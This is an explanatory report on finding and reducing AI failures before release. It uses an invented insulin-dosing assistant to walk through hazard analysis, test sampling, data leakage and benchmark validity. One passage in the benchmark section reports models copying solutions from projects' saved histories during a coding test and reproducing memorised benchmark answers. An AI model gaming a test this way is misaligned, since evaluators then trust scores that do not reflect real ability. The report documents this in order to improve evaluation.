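# Finding failures in AI systems and reducing their error rates before deployment

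## Errors, failures and the decision to release an AI system

Premarket testing of an AI system means finding out, before it is sold or released, how it goes wrong, how often, and whether its makers can reduce the error rate enough. The makers do most of this work, and outside evaluators and regulators do some. The systems include software that reads medical images, self-driving cars, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. All of these systems learn their behaviour from examples and all make errors, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining errors are few and mild enough for release.

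Suppose a company wants to sell a chat assistant that uses a language model to advise adults with type 2 diabetes on insulin doses. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can lower it until the person loses consciousness or dies. The company requires that the assistant recommend a dangerous dose in at most 1 of 10,000 conversations. At 100,000 conversations a day, that limit would still allow ten dangerous recommendations daily.

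Tests of real chatbots give some idea of how demanding the requirement is. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 patients' questions to four public chatbots and rated between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a use closer to the invented product in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*. They wrote 120 questions from imaginary caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes and high blood sugar, then counted how often a model advised an immediate extra dose without adequately warning that insulin still active from earlier doses could combine with it to cause an overdose. The share ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT, which the team tested through its chat interface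 on 50 of the questions. These figures do not transfer to the invented assistant, because the patients were children and a missing warning is a looser criterion than a dangerous dose. They do suggest that a general-purpose model would need a lot of work before it came near 1 in 10,000.

### Errors, failures, hazards and harm

An *error* is a single output that is wrong by an agreed standard. The assistant makes an error, for example, if it recommends 40 units of insulin to a user for whom a panel of specialists would accept 10 to 14. The standard has to be agreed because experts differ. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists assessed 300 treatment recommendations from three models that the researchers had trained further on patient records. Of these, 32 were judged potentially risky by at least one endocrinologist. Counting only those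 that a majority judged potentially risky would have given the same number or a smaller one, even though the models were the same.

A *failure* is an error, or a chain of errors, that makes the system miss a stated requirement. A misspelt drug name is an error, but it does not breach the requirement on dangerous doses. In a chain of errors, the assistant might lose track of an injection that the user mentioned three messages earlier, then calculate a dose that would have been right for someone who had taken nothing. Some engineers use the word more broadly. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) counts any deviation from expected performance as a failure. The narrower sense suits a release decision better because it ties every failure to a written requirement.

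A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the engineers can't control. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. For the insulin assistant, the hazard is that a user's screen shows a recommendation for too high a dose. The user may still come to no harm, either because they notice the error or because they eat a large dinner.

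The handbook also warns against confusing hazards with failures, since a hazard can arise while every part works as specified. Suppose the specification doesn't require the assistant to ask about kidney disease. Kidneys clear insulin from the blood, so people with kidney disease often need smaller doses, and an assistant that follows its specification will give some of them too much.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (Agarwal, 2021). The standard also lists incorrect information among its examples of hazards, which causes some confusion. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* points out that wrong information injures nobody directly and is only a link in a chain of causes. The assistant produces only text, so its errors can cause harm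 only if a person acts on them.

The *error rate* is the share of cases in a defined population of uses in which the system makes an error. The company's requirement concerns one kind of error, a dangerous dose, and counts each conversation as one case.

### Verification and validation

The checking has two purposes, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, takes its definitions of both from existing quality standards. *Verification* means checking whether the system meets its specification. For example, if the specification requires the assistant to ask for a current blood sugar reading before it suggests a dose, verification includes checking that it always does. *Validation* means checking whether the system meets the requirements of its intended use, which here means whether adults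 with type 2 diabetes get safe doses at home. The assistant that never asks about kidney disease could pass verification and fail validation. Testing, which follows a fixed and repeatable procedure, is one method of doing either.

Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development. A developer who reports that a model "did well in validation" may mean only that it did well on the data that helped to select it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the word to mean objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements of a specific intended use. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks makers to avoid the developers' usage in their submissions. The vocabulary has not settled, and NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for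 Evaluating AI Systems*, still invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI.

### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer traces the wrong result to a line of code, corrects the line, and can explain why the test will now pass. This kind of debugging works on the parts of the insulin assistant that are ordinary software, such as the code that converts blood sugar readings between units, but it does not work on the language model.

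Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats to argue that classical bug fixing is impossible for such systems. When the program mistakes a cat for a dog, no place in the code contains the mistake. The answer comes from many parameters, numbers that an algorithm adjusted until the program got as many training pictures right as possible, and nobody knows what each parameter means. The maker therefore has no single faulty line to correct, but can still train the model further or put a separate check behind it. Further training shifts many parameters at once and may spoil answers that used to be right, so the maker learns what a repair has done only by measuring again.

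The maker also usually cannot prove that no errors are left. According to NIST, formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and evaluators will often have to rely on probabilistic findings instead. Some error may be impossible to remove, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to AI systems' dependence on surroundings that change in ways the model cannot control. For example, if two users send the assistant the same words but need different doses because one of them left out a fact, it cannot give both the right dose unless it asks for the missing information.

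Outputs can also vary from one run to the next, even at "temperature 0". At this setting a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same question should get the same answer every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at Thinking Machines asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

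The cause was the way the server processes many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes with traffic and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. A tiny difference is enough to change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally probable, and the text diverges from there. When the researchers replaced the relevant code with versions that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

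*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences in answers to batch size and to the number and version of the graphics chips. It finds the effect strongest in models that reason at length before they answer, where an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature 0, the small model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

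Most such differences are harmless changes of wording. The ones that matter for the insulin assistant are those that change the dose. A question it answered safely on Monday may get a dangerous answer on Tuesday, even if nothing has been altered. A passed test therefore checks only one of the answers the assistant might give. Fixing the order of the arithmetic would help an engineer reproduce a fault, but the assistant could still repeat the same wrong dose.

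So the maker has to ask how many errors remain, and which. Wiesbrock remarks that we may well be satisfied with a picture classifier that errs in one case out of 10,000, and that a single counterexample does not show the system to be defective. This is easier to accept when the system classifies pet photographs than when it recommends insulin doses. One dangerous dose in a test gives little information about the error rate, but it proves that the hazard is real and shows the company what it looks like. The remaining errors may also cluster. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) links invented dosing advice to topics on which the training data are sparse or contradictory, which would concentrate the errors among patients with unusual conditions. Kishore and Navaneethan are computer scientists writing without a clinical co-author,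 and the link comes from their analysis of the literature, not from a measurement.

### Why a rate needs a population

Suppose the assistant has a second component, which reads each message and raises an alarm if the writer seems to have dangerously low blood sugar. Three numbers describe how well it works. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases it detects. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases it clears. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are true, which is what matters to the nurse who answers them.

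Let sensitivity and specificity both be 90%, and let 1% of messages come from people in danger. Of 10,000 messages, 100 are true cases, and the component detects 90 of them. The other 9,900 are not, and it wrongly raises an alarm on a tenth of those, 990. That makes 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are true, or about 8%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

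where prevalence is the share of true cases in the population. The same component, with the same sensitivity and specificity, gives very different results as prevalence changes:

| Prevalence | True alarms per 10,000 messages | False alarms per 10,000 messages | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | about 1,000 | 0.09% |

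A maker who tests on a collection in which half the examples are true cases, a convenient way to get enough of them, will get the results in the first row. The last row uses the prevalence in the company's own requirement, 1 in 10,000 conversations. At that prevalence, a filter of this quality that looked for dangerous doses would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every true one.

Overall accuracy depends on the population too. Wiesbrock imagines two careful testers of the dog-and-cat program, which recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The first tests it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. The second does the reverse and reports 86%. In Germany, with about three dogs to every four cats, the true figure is 90.7%. Both testers scored the program correctly, but their samples didn't have the same proportions of cats and dogs as the population it would be used on.

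The insulin assistant's overall rate of dangerous doses depends on the mix of people who use it. Suppose 5% of users have kidney disease, and the assistant gives a dangerous dose in 1 in 1,000 conversations with them and 1 in 20,000 with everyone else. If all users chat equally often, the overall rate is 0.975 in 10,000, so the assistant meets its requirement even though users with kidney disease face twenty times the risk of other users. In a clinic where 30% of patients have kidney disease, the same assistant's overall rate would be about 1 in 3,000. For this reason, the FDA cautions that acceptable performance in some subgroups can mask lower performance in others, and it looks at results for subgroups as well as for the whole intended population.

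The wording of a question can matter as much as the patient's condition. When Healey and colleagues added to their questions that the child took long-acting insulin plus mealtime doses, the rate of missing warnings fell to 38.3% or less in all four models they tested through programming interfaces. When the question mentioned a recent meal or injection, the models recommended an immediate dose less often, and the failure became very rare. The rate in real use therefore depends on how many caregivers mention the last meal, which researchers cannot determine from questions they made up.

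### Who decides, and in what order the work runs

Who decides whether to release an AI system depends on the product. Many medical devices need a regulator's permission first. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that FDA has authorised, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, none of them appeared to use generative AI, the kind that writes text. For other products, the maker or an outside body assesses whether the product conforms to a law. Car makers in the United States, for example, certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. For most language models, the developer alone decides. Which process applies often depends on the system's intended use. The insulin assistant would probably count as a medical device in the United States because it is meant to help patients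 treat a disease, while a general chatbot that answers the same question about insulin can be released without FDA review.

The work behind a release decision runs in roughly the same order whoever makes the decision. The company first lists the hazards so that it knows what to look for. It then tests the assistant on conversations that resemble real use and calculates from the results how high the true error rate could still be. Ordinary conversations seldom contain the worst cases, so the company searches for those deliberately and predicts how often they will occur among real users. It fixes what it can and retests, because a fix may have broken something else. Finally, it argues from this evidence that the assistant is safe enough for its intended use and submits the argument to the regulator. Most products go through these steps more than once, because the company returns to its list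 of hazards when it finds a failure that nobody expected.

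## Listing what could go wrong before testing begins

Engineers have several methods for listing hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the system part by part. In fault tree analysis, they work back from a harm to its causes, and in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examine who controls what.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) needs a description of the system's components, or of the steps in a process, and a team that knows them. For each component or step, the team lists the ways it could go wrong (its *failure modes*) and what would follow from each. The team then scores each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure would be hard to notice before it did harm. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and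 1,000. The team ranks the failure modes in a table by this number and works to make those above some cut-off rarer or easier to detect.

The method is popular in radiotherapy, where clinics often analyse hazards before they start using a new machine. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 published analyses, and 75% of them used FMEA. Part of a table for the insulin assistant, with invented scores, could look like this:

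| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Calculates too high a dose | Severe low blood sugar | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Unit converter | Takes a reading in mg/dL for one in mmol/L | Reading looks 18 times too high, so the dose is far too large | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Chat window | Garbles accented letters | Minor annoyance | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

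The converter's mistake ranks lowest because a blood sugar reading 18 times too high is usually impossible, and a simple range check would catch it.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree starts from a single harm, written at the top of a diagram. Analysts ask what could cause it, then ask the same about each cause until they reach events they have no reason to break down further. They join events with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or with an OR gate if any one is enough.

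For the insulin assistant, the harm at the top could be that a user injects an overdose on its advice. This happens only if a dangerous dose appears on the screen AND the user follows it. Suppose the company has added a separate program to check the model's doses. A dangerous dose then appears only if the model produces one AND the checker passes it. The model produces one if it miscalculates, OR loses track of an injection the user mentioned, OR receives a wrongly converted reading.

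If the analysts know the probabilities, they can calculate with the tree. For independent events:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is close to p₁ + p₂ when both are small

Suppose the model's miscalculations occur in 6 of every 100,000 conversations, lost injections in 3 and wrong readings in 1. Together they produce a dangerous dose in about 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the checker missed a tenth of the dangerous doses that engineers planted in a trial, the tree predicts that a dangerous dose will get through in about 1 in 100,000 conversations. This prediction assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's. But a checker that is itself a language model, reading the same conversation, may misunderstand the same sentence in the same way. At worst, it would pass every dangerous dose the model produced, and the rate would stay at 1 in 10,000.

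The engineer Nancy Leveson objects more generally in the *STPA Handbook* that such calculations treat failures as random events with a stable pattern, and that software and people do not behave that way. However, a developer can at least measure how often a language model makes errors in a defined population of conversations.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson developed STPA to deal with accidents in which no component fails. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had to switch off its engines at touchdown. Sensors on its legs detected contact with the ground, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

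Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes the method's four stages:

1. The analysts name the losses that the people concerned will not accept, such as a user's death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. They take each instruction, or *control action*, and ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too short or too long a time.
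4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about. Designers use these *loss scenarios* to choose safeguards.

In the control structure for the insulin assistant, the user controls their own blood sugar by injecting and eating, and a meter shows them the result. The assistant influences the user through its recommendations, but the only information it receives about the user's body is what the user types. A doctor sets limits on doses, and the company can change or withdraw the assistant. For the control action "recommend a dose", the third stage could produce this table:

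| The recommendation is | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|
| Withheld | A user with very high blood sugar takes no insulin |
| Given | A user whose blood sugar is already falling takes more insulin |
| Mistimed | The dose is correct for the meal, but the user has already injected for it |
| Stopped too soon | Doses go back to normal while an infection is still raising blood sugar |

The mistimed recommendation could happen when a user injects 12 units before dinner, forgets, and asks an hour later how much to take for the meal. The assistant recommends 12 units, which is correct for the meal and the reading, and the user injects again, taking twice the right amount in total. The FMEA table has no row for this because the model, the converter and the chat window all worked correctly. The gap is easy to see on the control diagram, where no arrow carries information about an injection back to the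 assistant unless the user types it. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes missing feedback and an incorrect picture of the controlled process among the causes of unsafe control actions, and both apply here. The company could make the assistant ask about recent injections every time, or connect it to an insulin pen that records them.

An FMEA team might also find this hazard if it mapped the whole process, including the user, and not just the software. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues mapped the whole process for proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026). They traced 33 of their 44 failure modes to people, procedures, communication or how people interact with the system.

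### Turning a hazard into a requirement

Mylius turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. The double-dose hazard becomes "the assistant must not recommend a full dose to a user who has already injected for the meal". The company cannot prove that the assistant will never do this, so it needs to set a tolerable failure rate. It also needs to rate the severity of the hazard to decide how strict that rate should be. To score the assistant's output, it needs a reference standard, which is the answer it will accept as correct.

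The double dose belongs in the highest severity class because it can kill. The company tolerates 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 conversations from all causes together, so it has to divide that allowance among the hazards. Suppose it gives a fifth to double doses, or 1 in 50,000 conversations, and expects that in 2% of conversations the user has already injected. Then:

tolerable rate in those conversations = tolerable rate overall / their share of all conversations = (1/50,000) / 0.02 = 1/1,000

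The requirement could now read: "When a user has already injected for a meal, whether or not they mention it, the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, as judged by a panel of specialists, in at most 1 of 1,000 conversations." Testers can check this with simulated users who have injected and say so only if the assistant asks. They choose which users to simulate based on the assistant's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is supposed to work.

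This arithmetic makes the limit looser as the situation becomes rarer. If only 0.2% of conversations involved an earlier injection, the limit would be 1 in 100. As with kidney disease, the company may want a separate limit for the users at risk.

### The trouble with multiplied scores

Few companies can deal with every hazard at once, and the risk priority number is a poor guide to which should come first. In the table for the insulin assistant, a potentially fatal overdose and garbled letters both score 240.

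Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the scores shouldn't be multiplied because they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also yield only 120 different products, and as many as 24 combinations share one product. Braband (2016) notes in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* that two hazards with the same product can differ almost a thousandfold in actual risk. He would keep the grid of likelihood and impact that many companies use, but without doing arithmetic on the scores.

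Engineers who commented on Wheeler's article offered several defences. One thought the debate about scoring distracted from the real purpose of making people think carefully about what could go wrong. Another sorted failure modes into classes by severity and used the product of the ranks only within a class. A third proposed replacing the ranks with real probabilities and a cost in dollars, so that multiplying them would be valid and give an expected loss, though he admitted that such figures are harder to get in practice than in theory.

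The car industry has moved towards putting severity first. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older rules already required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its three scores. The newer manual from the American and German industry associations uses a table of action priorities that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced this approach. Wheeler instead suggests writing the scores side by side, severity first, and sorting by the resulting code. One reader objected that this would rank 811 above 799, although the second hazard is only slightly less severe and far more likely to occur and escape notice.

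Emert and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but still multiply the ranks, using the products only to compare methods of checking treatment plans against a common baseline. In their model, checks based on the machine's log files cut the total score by 40.3% and checks based on measurement cut it by 34.7%. They stress that these figures are not estimates of clinical risk. But because the percentages come from multiplied ranks, numbering the categories differently could change them and, since the two results are close, perhaps reverse their order. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers between clinics at all, because teams use different scales and have different processes.

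The insulin company would do better to sort its hazards by severity and multiply only probabilities it has measured, as in a fault tree.

### What STPA offers for frontier models

Mylius proposes STPA for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but as of September 2025 none described a systematic way of finding hazards. He argues that STPA can reveal causes of hazards that unstructured discussion may miss, especially those that arise from interactions between people, organisations and software that are all working as designed. STPA also links every safeguard to the loss it is supposed to prevent, so analysts can see what to revisit when the system changes.

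Mylius's evidence is a single worked example. In it, STPA identified causes that were missing from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use), but the sketch was never intended to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. He recommends a trial in which one or two people apply the method to one threat, record the resources it takes and compare the results with those of the developer's current techniques.

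To illustrate the effort required, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, and the service was not a language model. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) describe the work in more detail in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. Their team met for an hour every month for a year, and each member spent several more hours on the analysis between meetings. They listed 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe, most of which arose from interactions between staff and the system. They could not measure whether the new safeguards reduced errors because the clinic changed its procedures during the study.

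Mylius concedes that the method relies on subjective judgement, but thinks this may be the best option for severe events with little data behind them. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* notes that STPA is also limited because it is a hazard analysis and not a risk assessment. It can show the insulin company that a second dose is dangerous, but the company still has to find out how often the assistant will recommend one.

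### How complete the lists are

Leveson writes in the handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but the published counts are harder to interpret. Hindmarsh and colleagues include a 2016 study in which Pawlicki's team analysed one radiotherapy process with both FMEA and STPA. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, while STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. These are different kinds of entry, so the totals do not show which list was more complete.

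Counts vary widely even among studies that use the same method. Three STPA studies of Ethos, a radiotherapy system that uses AI to adapt treatment to the patient's anatomy on the day, found 119, 18 and 496 unsafe control actions. The study that found 18 looked only at operational decisions. Foote and colleagues found 496, but their clinic ran Ethos alongside other makers' software and so had more manual steps to examine. A long list may simply mean that the analysts examined more of the system or divided it into smaller parts.

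Language models can produce such lists quickly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a combination. But the model also draws the control structure, and any controller it leaves out there gets no entries. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The lists were hard to compare. An early version reported total disagreement between models because they had given the same controllers different names. Matching entries by meaning later showed 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than matching them by shared words.

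Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy when language models completed parts of engineers' analyses. Language models are weaker at setting scores and limits. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent scoring of severity, occurrence and detection as a drawback of these models. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compares engineering documents written by models and by experts. The texts were very similar in an automatic comparison, but a close reading showed that the models set requirements too early, specified too much and gave unsupported estimates. The insulin company could let a model suggest hazards, but specialists should set the severities and tolerable rates.

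The most direct way to check a list of possible failures is to compare it with the failures that later occur. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026) pooled 300 failure modes from 11 studies, 49.6% of them high-risk. They searched two incident databases and found only two relevant reports. The pooled studies had already covered both incidents, but two are too few to show that the list is complete.

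*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that listed 122 failure modes before it began treating patients with Ethos, then recorded every irregularity for a year. Staff reported 126 irregularities, and routine checks caught most of them before treatment. Many matched the list, but some were new. In one case, the area to be treated turned out during a session to be longer than the machine could cover from a single position, and the software could not add a second position at that stage. The team spent about 100 hours revising the analysis, and preparing the meetings took roughly as long again. Two of the six highest-ranked risks on the new list came from steps that the hospital had added to make treatment safer.

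## Building and scoring a test that represents real use

A list of hazards gives the insulin company situations to test but doesn't show how common they are. To measure how often the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, the company needs a set of test conversations in which each kind of conversation appears about as often as it will in real use. It also needs a reliable way to decide which doses are dangerous.

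### Drawing the sample

The company starts from the intended use or, for a vehicle, the operational design domain. It divides that use or domain into conditions that could affect the result, finds out how common each is, and draws test cases at those frequencies. For the assistant, the conditions could include kidney disease, a recent injection, the unit of the blood sugar reading, and whether the user writes in a second language.

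The two testers in Wiesbrock's dog-and-cat example reported 94% and 86% because neither sampled the animals in the proportions found in Germany. Either could have reached the true figure with the pictures they already had, by weighting the program's result for each species (95% for cats, 85% for dogs) by its share of the population:

4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

The company can reweight old test results in the same way. Suppose it has 2,000 scored conversations, half of them with simulated users who have kidney disease, although only 5% of real users do. The assistant made 20 errors in that half and 1 in the other. The raw error rate is 1.05%, but the weighted rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195%. Nearly half of the weighted rate comes from a single error, so it is much less certain than a test of 2,000 conversations would suggest. Weighting also can't correct for conditions that the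 old test left out.

Testers of ordinary software often use combinatorial testing, which covers as many combinations of conditions as possible with few test cases. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so the share of cases that fail is not the error rate in real use.

### Wiesbrock's model of a railway

Conditions often depend on each other, which makes their joint frequencies hard to write down. Ten conditions with four possible values each have more than a million combinations. Wiesbrock proposes a solution and demonstrates it on the surroundings of a driverless train, which needs software to detect obstacles on the track.

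The modeller enters how common each value is on its own, such as how often it snows in a year or what share of railway lines are urban. Weather services and railway institutes can supply many of these figures. The modeller then roughly describes how the values depend on each other. For example, it never snows when it is warm, the temperature peaks around midday, and high-speed lines have longer and straighter sections than urban ones. An algorithm calculates a joint distribution that keeps the individual frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as those frequencies allow. A "noise" setting can loosen a dependency so that, for instance, fog still appears occasionally when the sun is high.

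Suppose it snows on 10% of days and is cold on 25%. If the two were independent, 7.5% of test days would be both warm and snowy. Under the rule that it snows only on cold days, 10% of days are cold with snow, 15% are cold without snow, and 75% are warm without snow.

The program can now draw test scenes from the model. It picks the weather, a type of line, three to seven sections of track, signals, road crossings and cars. At first these are categories, such as a "fast" car. The program then picks a number from each category's range, for example 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150, and a simulator can turn the result into images.

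In principle, the modeller should keep dividing the categories until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a category. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically and recommends making the model as fine-grained as is practical. He used uniform distributions as stand-ins for some frequencies, including the cars' speeds, and left an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system for later. The method makes a tester's assumptions about the world explicit, but nobody has yet shown how well it predicts error rates on a real railway.

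The insulin company would have more trouble finding out how often each kind of case occurs. Clinic records could show how many patients have kidney disease, but no institute counts how many people mention their last injection when they ask about a dose. The company would have to learn this from a supervised pilot or from records of similar conversations.

Under the FDA's draft guidance, collecting data at a single site is generally not enough to make it representative, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers may clean their training data, but should process test data only as the finished product would process real data. If the insulin company deleted misspelt or incomplete messages from its test, the test would be easier than real use.

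### Keeping test data out of training

A model may do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. This problem is called *data leakage*, and makers can reduce it by separating the data in several ways:

- **By site.** The FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. If every clinic in the test also supplied training data, the assistant might do well only because it had learned those clinics' habits.
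- **By patient.** All of one person's conversations should go either into training or into the test. Otherwise the assistant may simply remember that this person takes 12 units at dinner.
- **By date.** Conversations that took place after training ended cannot have been part of it.

The FDA also asks makers to describe how they keep the test data away from the developers.

Leakage is especially hard to prevent with language models because their training data include so much of the public internet. Many developers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and most are public. A benchmark is *contaminated* when its questions or answers get into a model's training data.

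OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that models had partly memorized. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model passes a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three reproduced details from memory. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's model reproduced details of the description and the official solution word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI stopped reporting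 scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

A model can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. The insulin company should therefore write its own test conversations, keep them private, and check that the assistant can't look up the specialists' answers during the test.

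### When a benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close together, near the highest score so far, that their scores no longer show which is better. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each of 60 text benchmarks with the gap that chance could produce. They found that nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated and that older benchmarks were saturated more often.

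The exact share depends on how they estimated chance variation. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When they counted every question, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. They also found that keeping test questions private gave little protection, though this evidence is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

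Models that saturate a benchmark may have mastered its task and still not be safe enough for the insulin company's purpose. Two models that both score 97% on a diabetes exam could differ tenfold in how often they recommend a dangerous dose.

A benchmark should also measure what its name suggests, a property researchers call *construct validity*. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% drew at least some of their questions at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results,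 and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate because experts who classified the same article agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how it handles harder ones. Similarly, medical exam questions usually state every fact needed for the answer, but the insulin assistant's users leave facts out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the model's capabilities. A company that did this might conclude from a high exam score that its assistant is safe for patients at home.

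### Deciding which answers are wrong

Once the assistant has answered, somebody must compare its doses with the reference standard, which the FDA defines as the best available representation of the truth about each case. If clinicians set the standard, the agency wants to know how many took part, what qualifications they had, what information they received, how much they disagreed and how the maker settled disagreements. It also recommends that people label data without knowing each other's decisions.

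The result can depend on what the specialists know. If a user has already injected for dinner but doesn't mention it, a specialist who reads only the conversation may find the assistant's recommendation of 12 units reasonable, while one who knows about the injection will call it dangerous. The company's requirement covers unmentioned injections, so the specialists must see the full facts. They should also write down the doses they would accept before they see the assistant's recommendation, because seeing it first might influence them.

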